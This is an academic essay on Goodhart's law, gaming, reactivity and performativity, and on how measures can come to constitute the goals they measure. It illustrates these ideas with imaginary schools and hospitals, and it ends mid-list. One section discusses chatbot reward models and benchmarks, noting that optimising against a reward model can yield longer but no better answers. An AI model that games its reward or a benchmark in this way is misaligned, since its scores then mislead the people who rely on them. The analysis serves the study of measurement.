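# Measures that help constitute the goals they measure

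## Measures, goals and the assumption behind Goodhart's law

People use numbers to stand for things they cannot easily observe, such as a test score for what a school teaches, a citation count for the worth of a scientist's work, or a benchmark result for the ability of an AI system. If enough people use such a number to guide their decisions for long enough, it can help constitute the goal it was used to measure, because a good result becomes part of what they mean by reaching that goal. Some sociologists argue that this happened with rankings of American law schools.

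Suppose a school gives its pupils a yearly test in reading and mathematics. At first, the teachers treat the average score much as a doctor treats a temperature reading. They look for a cause when it is low, but a high score does not convince them that the school is good, because they also care whether the pupils read for pleasure and can argue fairly. Then the district begins to publish the scores. Parents use them to choose where to live, the head uses them to hire, and new teachers arrive who have never known the school without published scores. Ten years later, a visitor asks one of these teachers what makes this a good school, and she answers that its scores are high. She means that the high scores are what make it good, not that they are evidence of something else.

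Four things in this example are easily confused. The school is the object being measured, and the average score is the measure, or indicator. The standard is the set of criteria by which people judge whether the school is good. It once included reading for pleasure but no longer does. The purpose is what schooling is for, for example that children grow up able to think and to run their own lives. People can judge a standard by the purpose, as a parent does when complaining that the school has forgotten what it is there for.

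Each of these can change while the others stay the same. A teacher who drills old test papers may raise the indicator without improving the object, which is gaming. A head who drops music for extra mathematics has changed the object. Sociologists use the term reactivity when people change what they do because someone measures them, and economic sociologists use a related term, performativity, when the use of a theory affects the thing it describes. The teacher who answered the visitor may not have changed any of her lessons, but she holds a different standard from her predecessors. Most of the best-known writing on proxies, meaning indicators that people pursue in place of the goals they stand for, deals with scores that rise while schools stay the same or get worse, and much less of it deals with cases like hers.

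### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they adopted an intermediate target, the growth of some measure of the money stock. Statistical work supported this approach. At the Bank of England, Charles Goodhart and a colleague had estimated equations for the demand for money, and Price, another economist there, had concluded that such equations explained the past well enough to guide policy. Hacche then re-examined these findings in light of more recent experience in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

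At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His paper is now easiest to find as a chapter, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned online text that reads as his own first-person account, each country had picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past relation to nominal incomes, and by 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could account for some of that, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregate that the authorities had chosen as their target. The text describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it.

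It also offers a mechanism. People under a new form of control have a reason to adjust their behaviour to meet the target, which is the core of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Goodhart adds that the controllers, having set a target, want to show success, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the result.

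Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, noticed the same problem independently and possibly first, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his version, which holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure they are under to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. The evidence for this was largely anecdotal, though some of the anecdotes are hard to dismiss. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, a school experiment paid outside contractors according to individual pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, which most people thought scandalous. In their defence,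 the contractors argued that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that one test.

The wording that most people now quote came later. Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting, wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second degree, which distinguishes less between students as more people expect one. She also argued that audit "does more than monitor".

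These are different claims, though people often cite them as one. Goodhart's concerns a correlation between two quantities, which can collapse without anything getting worse. Campbell thought that both the indicator and the process under observation would suffer, and he put both as a matter of degree. Strathern's sentence leaves out the statistics and the controlling authority. It is also categorical, which makes it more memorable than Campbell's and probably less accurate. McIntyre (2000) likens the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, reasoning that measuring a system usually disturbs it. That comparison misses Goodhart's condition, since the monetary relations had looked stable under measurement and he blamed the attempt to use them for control.

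All of them assume that what people wanted stays the same. Central banks, for example, wanted low inflation both before and after the money targets failed. A measure can only be good or bad as a measure of something, so anyone who says it has got worse treats that thing as fixed.

### A fixed goal and a measure that drifts from it

Manheim and Garrabrant turned the adage into a set of definitions. A regulator wants to maximise a goal G, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, but cannot observe it. The regulator therefore works with a proxy M, which also assigns a number to every state, and in the simplest case accepts only those states where M exceeds some cut-off. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relation between M and G collapse. They distinguish four variants:

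- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so whoever picks the highest values of the proxy also picks lucky noise, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: hard selection leads into a range where proxy and goal no longer relate as they did in the data.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher in charge of the grades simply changes them.
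- Adversarial: other people with other goals exploit the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of Indians who bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

How much harm follows is a further question, and here a mathematical model helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a large pool of candidates, which could be research papers, strategic plans or possible settings of a neural network. Each candidate has a true score G that may be impossible to compute, and a measured score M. The difference between them is the discrepancy ξ, so that

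M = G + ξ.

For most of the paper, ξ is independent of G. If ε is the ratio of the standard deviation of ξ to that of G, the correlation between M and G across the whole pool is 1/√(1 + ε²), which is close to 1 when ε is small. The measure becomes a target when only the top fraction α of candidates by M is kept. The quantity of interest is then the correlation between M and G among the remaining candidates as α shrinks.

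The result depends on the tail of ξ, that is, on how quickly large errors become rare. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation among the selected candidates falls towards zero, but so slowly that it hardly matters. For ε = 0.1, the paper's rule of thumb predicts trouble only when about one candidate in five billion trillion is selected. If the goal is bounded and the probability of large errors falls exponentially, selection helps up to a point, after which M keeps rising but the average G stays the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, where further optimisation is useless but does no damage.

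Power-law errors, where very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve, behave worse. If such an error is at least x, the expected overshoot beyond x grows in proportion to x. A poor candidate needs a bigger error than a good one to clear the same cut-off, and so tends to exceed it by more. Suppose true scores run from 0 to 1, the cut-off is 4 and the error density falls off with the power 3.5. Among candidates who clear the cut-off, those with the best possible true score have an expected measured score of 6, and those with the worst have 6.67. A higher measured score in this group is now a sign of a worse candidate, an effect called strong Goodhart. As the cut-off rises, the average true score of the selected candidates first climbs, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection.

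El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough warning based on the thick-tailed cases. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting a smaller group than about the top half may already be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Most school districts would consider a test very good if it correlated at 0.9 with the real quality of their schools.

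In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the strong assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They find that when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among survivors still vanishes, but the average goal rises without limit. They call this case benign. In a heavy-tailed example where large errors go with low true scores, the average goal falls to its minimum, and *faster* when the tail of the error is lighter. The outcome therefore depends on how error and goal are related as well as on the tail.

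But dependence in this sense describes the pool of candidates. For example, the bad ones might have larger errors. In all of these results, the values of G are fixed before anyone picks M, and adopting or using M doesn't change a candidate's true score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang come closest to relaxing this assumption in a small simulation of a recommender system, where the user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure used to choose among algorithms underestimates this drift because it gives the user's original taste a weight of 50, when the true weight is 5. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The best true score was 56,539. They acknowledge that so simple a model is not compelling evidence about practice. Although tastes change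 in the simulation, the formula that turns tastes and content into a true score stays fixed, and no user comes to think that satisfaction is simply what the measure records.

A modeller could include people's standards in the "state of the world" in Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, which would allow those standards to change. But G would still be a single, fixed evaluation of every world, including worlds whose inhabitants judge differently, and someone would have to say whose evaluation it is.

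### Reward models and benchmarks

Two measures commonly used in AI development have the same form. The first is the reward model. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so the developers of a chatbot show people many thousands of pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question, and ask them to mark the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer, adjusting it until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the usual version, only the gap between two scores matters. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that people will split evenly. If the gap is one point, it predicts that about 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and if the gap is two points, about 88%.

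A reward model is useful because it can score answers no person has read. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This repeats many times, usually with a penalty that keeps the chatbot from straying too far from where it started. The score is M, and G is whatever makes an answer good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of M diverging from G. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality in the comparisons. The reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality, and optimising against it yields answers that are longer but no better.

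A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its makers might collect 500 mathematics problems, settle the correct answers, and decide how to score a right answer in the wrong format. Anyone can then run an AI system on the problems and report the percentage solved, and people can compare these percentages because every system faces the same problems. The system is the object and the percentage is the indicator, which readers usually take to stand for something much broader, such as mathematical ability. A developer who keeps whichever version of a system scores best is selecting on M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang object to fixed tests in general because an algorithm, once in use, changes the people and the data it will encounter next, and a test written beforehand cannot measure those changes.

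On this picture, a good answer or real mathematical ability already exists, and the reward model or benchmark approximates it more or less badly. The contractors in Texarkana denied that their case had any such gap, since on their reading the contract had made the score the goal. The teacher at the imaginary school reached much the same position without a contract, after living with the scores for years. For her and her colleagues, one would have to write the goal as G_M, the goal as people hold it after they adopt the measure M. The discrepancy is then M − G_M, and pressure on the measure can change both terms. What happens to Goodhart's law if G depends on M?

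## Performativity, reactivity, self-fulfilling prophecy and gaming told apart

Answering that question requires first identifying the cases where the goal really has changed. In most of the cases writers on measurement discuss, something else has changed, such as how people work or what they report. Social scientists describe these effects as reactivity, gaming, self-fulfilling prophecy or performativity, and they often use one term where another would fit better. A hypothetical hospital helps to distinguish them.

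Suppose a health ministry gives every hospital between one and five stars, and looks only at the average number of days that patients wait for an operation. An average of 30 days or less earns five stars. One hospital operates on 100 patients a year. Eighty have simple complaints and wait 30 days, and twenty need complicated surgery and wait 180 days, so the average is 60 days and the hospital gets two stars. Any of the following might happen next:

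- The managers open the operating theatres at weekends. Every wait halves, and the average falls to 30 days.
- The managers move the twenty complicated cases to an "under review" list, which the ministry does not count. The average again falls to 30 days, although nobody gets an operation any sooner.
- A clerk at the ministry publishes five stars by mistake. Good surgeons and nurses see the rating and apply for jobs, the hospital fills its vacancies, and three years later its waits are short enough to earn five stars.
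- The hospital carries on exactly as before. The people of the town used to call it a good hospital, because its surgeons were careful and its patients recovered well. After fifteen years of reading star ratings they think that good care simply is fast care, and they call it a poor one.

### Reactivity and gaming

The concept of reactivity began as a problem in experimental design. In a 1957 paper Donald Campbell, the psychologist who later warned that social indicators become corrupted under pressure, called a measure reactive when it changes the thing it measures. Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) drew heavily on that paper for its list of twelve factors that can undermine an experiment's conclusions. One is that taking a test can alter a person's score on the next test, so a researcher may credit a new teaching method with a gain that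 came from practice. Another is that a test beforehand can make people more or less responsive to the treatment. For instance, pupils who have just answered questions about road safety may watch a road-safety film more closely than other pupils. If the film appears to work, the researcher has shown this only for pupils who took the test.

An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes growing evidence that filling in a questionnaire can change people, contrary to what psychologists usually assume. The evidence is most compelling for the emotional reactions of people answering questions about an illness that matters to them personally.

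*Rankings and Reactivity*, by the sociologists Espeland and Sauder, applies the laboratory term "reactivity" to media rankings of American law schools. They use it for responses to evaluation and observation as well as to measurement. Experimenters want to get rid of such responses, but a ministry that publishes hospital ratings usually hopes for them. The weekend operations and the "under review" list are both cases of reactivity, because the term applies whether or not the hospital gets better and whether or not the number stays accurate.

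In *Reflexive Measurement*, Michelson (2023) distinguishes measurements that change the phenomenon from those that change only the data. When people lie to a pollster, the survey contains false answers but their opinions stay the same. He also counts a change as a reaction only if the people involved know about the measurement. In his example, a researcher counting cars at a junction keeps stepping on the cable that powers the traffic light. This changes the traffic, but the drivers are not reacting to the study because they don't know about it. Similarly, if nurses spent so many hours compiling figures for the ministry's rating that operations ran late, the delay would not be a reaction to being rated.

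Gaming is narrower and includes the managers' list but not the weekend operations. Most people mean gaming when they cite Goodhart's law, but the law also covers cases where nobody cheats, such as Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant.

Whether something counts as gaming depends on what the indicator is supposed to measure. Suppose the managers staff the weekend theatres by cancelling follow-up appointments. This is an honest improvement if the stars are meant to measure waiting times, since patients wait half as long, but it may be gaming if they are meant to measure the overall quality of care. The managers and their critics could sincerely disagree about whether it is gaming.

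### Self-fulfilling prophecies

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) starts from the sociologist W. I. Thomas's remark that situations people define as real have real consequences. Merton then tells the story of the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails, although it would have survived for years without the rumour. A self-fulfilling prophecy, as Merton defines it, begins with "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this was peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

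Merton's main subject was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions because they believed black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation of their belief. As evidence that exclusion came first, Merton cited the fact that black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit black members.

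His requirement that the first belief be false is a problem. The sociologist Kieran Healy relays an objection Daya Krishna made in 1971. A bank that stays open also depends on its depositors' belief that it is sound, so their confidence is self-fulfilling, just as their panic would be. If the depositors' beliefs are part of the bank's condition, it is hard to say what that condition was independently of them.

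Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem by requiring a belief that is "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have produced a different reality. Suppose police believe an unruly crowd is violent and attack it, and the crowd fights back. There may be no fact about whether the crowd was violent to begin with, but if it would have gone home peacefully had the police held back, their belief was self-fulfilling. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved wrongly think the belief followed the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know this, so he does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

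Espeland and Sauder's version is wider than Merton's because it includes reactions to a measure that confirm the expectations built into it, whether or not those expectations were false at first. The mistaken five stars fit Merton's definition. Suppose, however, that two hospitals have averages of 30 and 31 days, and one gets five stars and the other four. Both ratings are correct, but if the best nurses all apply to the five-star hospital, a trivial difference may become a large one. The wider version is more useful for ratings and rankings because published scores exaggerate small differences more often than they are plainly wrong.

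Biggs's review of the evidence should make people cautious about how often any of this happens. He finds little evidence that bank runs often made solvent banks fail, although runs did hit sound banks. In the American panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened looked no different beforehand from banks that came through unscathed. But in the Chicago panic of 1932, which he identifies as the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors in fundamental ways.

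The evidence on schools is similar. Researchers chose pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils had unusual potential. Across experiments that used an IQ test, the chosen pupils ended up 0.32 of a standard deviation ahead of the others under the most favourable conditions, so about 63% of them scored above the other group's median. The effect is real but modest. Outside experiments, teachers' expectations mostly match their pupils' earlier results, so there are fewer mistaken expectations to come true. Likewise, when a hospital gets five stars and then performs well, the first explanation to consider is that it was already good.

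### Performativity

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who says "I promise to pay" is making a promise, not reporting one. The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, arguing that "discourse acts on its object" (quoted in Mäki, 2013, *Performativity*). On his view, a formula for pricing financial contracts can change how traders behave, whereas Newton's laws do not change how apples fall.

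Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of science who turned to the study of finance, divided this broad claim into kinds:

- *Generic performativity*: people in the economy, such as traders or regulators, use some piece of economics, which may be a theory, a model or a set of data.
- *Effective performativity*: their use of it has an effect on economic processes.
- *Barnesian performativity*: their use of it makes those processes more like the model. The name honours Barry Barnes, a sociologist who pictured society as shared knowledge about itself that people confirm by acting on it.
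- *Counterperformativity*: their use of it makes those processes less like the model.

Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity are both types of effective performativity, which is a type of generic performativity. Mäki objects that Austin's speaker performs an act merely by uttering the words, whereas MacKenzie's types of performativity involve ordinary causes and effects.

Star ratings serve as the model here if people use them to predict how long a new patient will wait. When family doctors look up the ratings before referring a patient, that is generic performativity. It becomes effective performativity when they start sending more patients to five-star hospitals. The extra patients may then lengthen the queue, so that people who chose a hospital for its short wait face a long one, which is counterperformativity. Merton called this pattern the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote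 but did not pursue it. If the ratings also attract good staff who shorten the queue, that part of the effect is Barnesian performativity. Both effects can occur in the same hospital in the same year, and we can only tell which is larger from the figures.

Biggs treats MacKenzie's Barnesian performativity as another name for Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. The two overlap a great deal, but performativity depends on people using a measure rather than believing it. A nurse who has never thought about star ratings may still end up at a five-star hospital because her recruitment agency lists vacancies in order of stars. Her work there then helps make the rating accurate, even though she holds no belief about it. This matters for any measure built into software or routine paperwork, because people may follow it without noticing.

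### Three questions to ask of any case

To sort a new case, one can ask whether the measure changes anyone's behavior, whether it becomes more accurate or less accurate, and whether the change is in the object, the standard or only the number.

| Notion | Does behaviour change because of the measure? | Does the measure become more or less accurate? | What changes? | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
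| Reactivity | Yes | More, less or neither | The object, the number or both | Managers open the theatres at weekends |
| Gaming | Yes | Less | Only the number | Managers move twenty patients to another list |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy (Merton) | Yes | More, after a false start | The object | Good staff follow five stars published by mistake |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy (Espeland and Sauder) | Yes | More | The object | Good staff choose the 30-day hospital over the 31-day one |
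| Generic performativity | Only in that people use the measure | Not necessarily | Perhaps nothing | Doctors look up the stars |
| Effective performativity | Yes | More, less or neither | The object | Doctors send more patients to five-star hospitals |
| Barnesian performativity | Yes | More | The object | New staff bring waits into line with the stars |
| Counterperformativity | Yes | Less | The object | Extra patients lengthen the queue at a fast hospital |
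| Change of standard | Not necessarily | Depends on the standard | The standard | The town equates good care with fast care |

The managers change what they do by adding the weekend operations, and the hospital changes as a result. The average measured waiting correctly at 60 days and still does at 30.

Managers who use the "under review" list also change what they do, but only on paper. The published average is 30 days while the true average for all 100 patients is still 60, so the measure has become less accurate. If every hospital used the same trick to the same extent, the averages would all be wrong, but the hospitals might still be ranked in the right order. A patient choosing between hospitals would lose little, but a minister who wanted to know whether waits were falling nationally would be badly misled.

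The clerk's mistake changes how applicants behave, even if the managers never react to the rating. The hospital improves until it deserves its five stars, so the rating becomes accurate without anyone correcting it.

The town differs from all of these cases. Patients there wait as long as they ever did, so the hospital has not responded to the rating by getting faster. Its figures are honest, so nobody has gamed them. No prediction about the hospital has come true either, because nothing about it has changed. A woman who left fifteen years ago and came back now could go through the hospital's records with her old neighbours, agree with them on every wait, staffing level and recovery, and still disagree about whether it is a good hospital. If she came back instead to the hospital that had received five stars by mistake, she would read its records and agree that it had improved.

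Whether the measure has become more accurate in the town depends on what good care means. If it means what it meant fifteen years ago, two stars were a poor guide to this hospital then and still are. If it means fast care, two stars are an excellent guide. In the notation for a goal that depends on its measure, M has stayed the same and G_M has moved towards it, so the discrepancy M − G_M has shrunk although neither the hospital nor its rating has changed.

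Judging a hospital is a kind of behaviour, so in a loose sense the town is another case of reactivity. People who equate good care with fast care will probably also act on that view in time, by travelling to faster hospitals or voting for politicians who promise them, and this will put pressure on their own hospital. Real cases will therefore usually combine a changed standard with changed behaviour. But if the town has only one hospital within reach and no say in how it is run, its residents can change their standard completely and the hospital may be unaffected.

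### Is performativity trivial or implausible?

In a 2006 essay on MacKenzie's book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, Healy argued that performativity is easy to defend only as a modest claim. An options exchange, unlike Halley's comet, exists only because people keep acting in certain ways. In that sense people "perform" every economy, which Healy finds true but "not very interesting". At the other extreme, he calls it "obviously false" that any formula would have made itself true if people with enough authority had put it forward.

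MacKenzie rejects the extreme claim too. An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a price fixed in advance. He asks readers to imagine that an algebra mistake had produced a formula giving half or double the proper value of an option, and that everyone had used it. Either the buyers or the sellers would have lost money systematically, other traders would have profited from the error, and the arrangement would not have lasted.

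Healy asks whether anything interesting lies between these extremes that sociologists did not already understand. He regards much of what MacKenzie describes, such as founding an exchange or persuading regulators that options were not gambling, as familiar institution-building, but he accepts one mechanism as new. Traders used the formula to find options whose prices were out of line with each other, and their trading tended to remove the discrepancies. Academic economists tested the formula by looking for the same discrepancies, so traders who used the model helped it pass its test.

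But Healy points out that traders with a faulty formula could have searched for discrepancies in the same way, and they would have lost money. He concludes that the formula was a real discovery about how a social practice works, and that the discovery then changed the practice. He compares it to Wittgenstein's example of a game in which whoever starts can always win by a simple trick. Once somebody points out the trick, the players cannot go on as they did before.

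This seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests that an interesting middle version would need evidence that the world fit the model badly before people adopted it and better afterwards, with the greatest improvement where they used it most. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes. For options, credit became easier to get, computers became faster and brokers' fixed commissions disappeared over the same period, and each of these changes made the model's assumptions more realistic whether or not traders consulted it.

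The hardest requirement for the middle version is that there were several formulas or measures people could have kept using, and that the outcome depended on which one they used. If only the correct formula could have survived, its success is just a discovery, and if any formula could have survived, the extreme claim is true.

An experiment by Salganik and Watts, described by Biggs, comes close to testing this for a simple measure. They put songs by real groups on a website and showed how often users had downloaded each one. Partway through, they inverted the counts, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Users then downloaded the worst songs more and the best ones less, so the false counts began to come true. Over time, the very best songs climbed back up. The counts influenced what users downloaded, but the quality of the songs limited that influence. This limit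 is probably weaker for songs than for options, because someone who downloads a dull song loses only a few minutes, while a trader with a bad formula loses money.

Researchers could compare hospitals on either side of the boundary between four and five stars. Hospitals with averages of 30 and 31 days are nearly identical, but they get different ratings. If those that just earned five stars then attract better staff and outperform the others, the stars probably helped create the difference. Campbell and Stanley included this kind of comparison, known as regression-discontinuity analysis, among the sixteen designs they reviewed.

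That comparison would miss the change in the town, where the hospital stays the same. To detect a change of standard, researchers would have to compare how different people judge the same hospital. They could describe one hospital's waits, its errors and how well its patients recover, then ask people in places with and without star ratings how good it is. The description would have to include recovery because people might otherwise mark down a slow hospital on the assumption that long waits are a sign of careless treatment, which would be a belief about the facts and not a different standard. If people who live with star ratings still gave more weight to waiting, and had not done so before the ratings began, the ratings would be the likely cause.

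Healy's dilemma applies here too. A town's idea of good care trivially has social origins, and a ministry could not plausibly persuade people to judge hospitals by how many windows they have. People wanted quick treatment long before anyone published star ratings. The claim worth testing is that the ratings led people to give speed more weight, and careful surgery less, than they otherwise would have.

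## What it means for a measure to help constitute a goal

If star ratings lead a town to give speed more weight, they cause the change, much as an advertising campaign might. The claim that a measure helps *constitute* a goal is different, and is easiest to understand through promises.

Saying "I promise to pay you" in the right circumstances is itself making a promise, not something that causes one. *How to Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962) gives other examples, such as naming a ship, leaving a watch to a brother in a will, and betting sixpence that it will rain tomorrow. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship has not named it, and a bet needs somebody to take it. When such conditions are not met, the act may be void, but Austin would not call the words false, because the speaker was not describing anything.

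Later in the lectures he lists verbs for delivering a finding on evidence, including "measure", "grade", "rank" and "rate". His most useful example here is the umpire. When an umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out. Yet the umpire was trying to judge correctly what happened, and a photograph may show that the ball never touched the bat. In making the call, the umpire both settles whether the batsman must leave the field and gives a fallible opinion on whether the batsman hit the ball.

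### Does Mäki's objection apply to measures?

Mäki uses Austin's idea to criticize MacKenzie's typology of performativity. Before a pricing model can affect a market, traders have to learn it, calculate with it, persuade colleagues and place orders, and the process can fail at any of these steps. There are no such steps between saying "I promise" and having promised. A market can also resemble a model to varying degrees, whereas a person who promises to pay 100 euros tomorrow has promised exactly that sum.

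Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, suggested that economics acts on people as a norm, so that teaching them about self-interested agents helps create such agents, much as a priest's words create a marriage. Mäki replies that the priest's words create the marriage there and then, whereas a lecture on self-interest can at most encourage students to be selfish. He accepts that markets contain many acts of Austin's kind, such as a trader closing a deal by saying "done". These acts are constitutive links in a longer causal chain, and he objects that calling the whole chain "performativity" makes them impossible to pick out.

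He seems right about models that people consult, but an institution can also write a measure into its rules. Suppose the health ministry decrees that any hospital with an average wait of 30 days or less is a "priority hospital" and may set its own budget. Being a priority hospital then consists in having such an average, rather than being caused by it, and no manager has to persuade anyone. An exchange could likewise write a pricing formula into its rules by settling contracts at whatever price the formula gives. So the real contrast is between consulting something and writing it into a rule, and institutions probably write grades and counts into rules more often than economic models.

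The decree is what the philosopher John Searle called a constitutive rule. Regulative rules govern something people already do, as table manners govern eating. Searle writes in *Constitutive Rules* that constitutive rules make new forms of behaviour possible, as the rules of chess make checkmate possible. The philosopher Placani quotes the formula for these rules from Searle's 1969 book, "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is an average wait of 30 days or less, Y is a priority hospital and C is the ministry's scheme. The patients' 30-day wait is a brute fact, which needs no institution, while the hospital's priority is an institutional fact, which needs one.

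Guala and Hindriks argue in *A Unified Social Ontology* (2014) that such rules are not fundamental, because one can derive them from ordinary rules of the form "if X, do Y" by introducing a new term. On this view, the ministry's officials follow the rule "if the average is 30 days or less, let the managers set the budget", and "priority hospital" is shorthand for a hospital they treat that way. On either account, the number determines how the officials treat the hospital, so the dispute matters little here. The view is still a useful warning that calling a hospital a priority creates little if the ministry then treats it like every other hospital.

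A status such as "priority hospital" is also not yet a goal, since the managers may want priority while the patients want good care. For the measure to help constitute good care, its result has to be part of the standard by which people judge care, but no authority needs to decree that standard. In the imaginary school, years of published scores *caused* the teacher to believe that high scores are what make a school good, without anyone ordering her to believe it. Because she holds that standard, a high score is *part of* the school's being good in her eyes. Mäki's distinction is therefore compatible with the idea of a constitutive measure, but anyone who claims to have found one must show what people's standard now contains and, separately, that the measure caused them to adopt it.

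### Trials and fair bets

The umpire's case shows that a decision can settle a status even though something other than the decision determines the right answer. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) explains when there is such an independent right answer and when there is not.

In a criminal trial, the court should convict the defendant if and only if she committed the offence, and whether she did so does not depend on the trial. No set of rules can guarantee the correct verdict, so even a court that follows every rule may convict an innocent person. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice. His example of perfect procedural justice, which he thinks is rare, is a cake divided by someone who must take the last piece and therefore cuts equal slices. Austin pointed out that a jury's verdict makes the defendant a convicted felon, but the verdict does not affect whether she committed the offence.

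In a fair bet, the procedure itself makes the outcome fair. Suppose two friends each bring £20 and toss a coin for equal stakes until one of them has all £40. If both joined in freely and neither cheated, the outcome is fair, or at least not unfair, and it would have been equally so had the other friend won. No final distribution is correct independently of the tosses. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, and adds that people must actually carry out the procedure. If one friend had stolen the other's £20, he would also have ended up with £40, but that outcome would not be fair just because fair bets could have produced it.

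A measure that works like a trial can give a wrong result even when everyone applies it properly, but one that works like a fair bet cannot. People can still object that the bettors should not have been gambling.

### Intelligence as the tests test it

It is harder to see how a measure could work like a fair bet when no rulebook defines what it measures. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring seemed to claim that intelligence tests did. The American army had tested its recruits during the First World War, and the news that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen had caused alarm. The journalist Walter Lippmann was sceptical of the tests, and wrote in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that they were quite different from a foot rule, because people had learned to isolate length and weight in anything from soldiers to bricks, but had not learned to isolate intelligence.

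In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring accepted the narrow definition that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and he conceded that the ordinary word means much more. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, but Boring saw no conflict with his definition. He thought the surgeons had special abilities that were not intelligence in the tested sense, and that their low scores implied only that they had mastered their profession relatively late.

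A few years later the physicist Percy Bridgman generalized this way of thinking into what is known as operationalism. He worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, which made him wonder what a concept means when nobody can measure it. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Strictly, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light would then be two concepts. Boring took up the idea for psychology and seems to have coined the word "operationism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

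The standard objection to strict operationalism, which the encyclopedia credits to Donald Gillies, is that it makes every measure automatically valid. If intelligence is whatever a given test tests, a quiz about baseball perfectly measures its own kind of intelligence. A psychologist who replaced the quiz with something better would be measuring a different thing rather than improving the test. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that sciences often need to revise how they measure their central concepts as they learn more, which strict operationalism would hinder. *Operationism again* points out that the problem arises even for a single ruler, because anyone who measures a table twice and takes both readings as readings of one length already has an idea of length apart from either measurement. Psychologists came to discuss this problem as construct validity, the degree to which a test measures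 the quality it is named after.

Boring's article goes beyond his slogan. He writes that no test measures pure intelligence, that intelligence is a "common factor" behind success in many different tests, and that psychologists can measure it roughly but not very finely. A score cannot be a rough measure of itself, so he must have thought of intelligence as something a test could measure badly. Bridgman later admitted that his sentence about synonymy went too far when taken out of context.

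The objection is strong against defining something that exists independently of measurement, such as length, by one way of measuring it. It is much weaker against the ministry's decree. The ministry invented the category of priority hospitals, so its 30-day rule is automatically right about which hospitals belong to it. Critics would have to argue that the rule serves patients badly, which is an objection based on the purpose of health care rather than the accuracy of the measure.

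### Five relations between a measure and a goal

Using the imaginary school and its published test scores, one can put the possible relations in order of strength:

1. *The measure is evidence only.* Teachers look for a cause when the average is low, and think no worse of the school if there turns out to be an innocent one.
2. *The measure changes the object.* The head drops music to make room for mathematics.
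3. *The measure causes people to revise the standard.* Parents come to care more about arithmetic and less about music, but they care about arithmetic itself, and the scores are still only evidence of it.
4. *The measure is one criterion within the standard.* Parents think that high scores are part of what makes a school good, along with pupils who read for pleasure.
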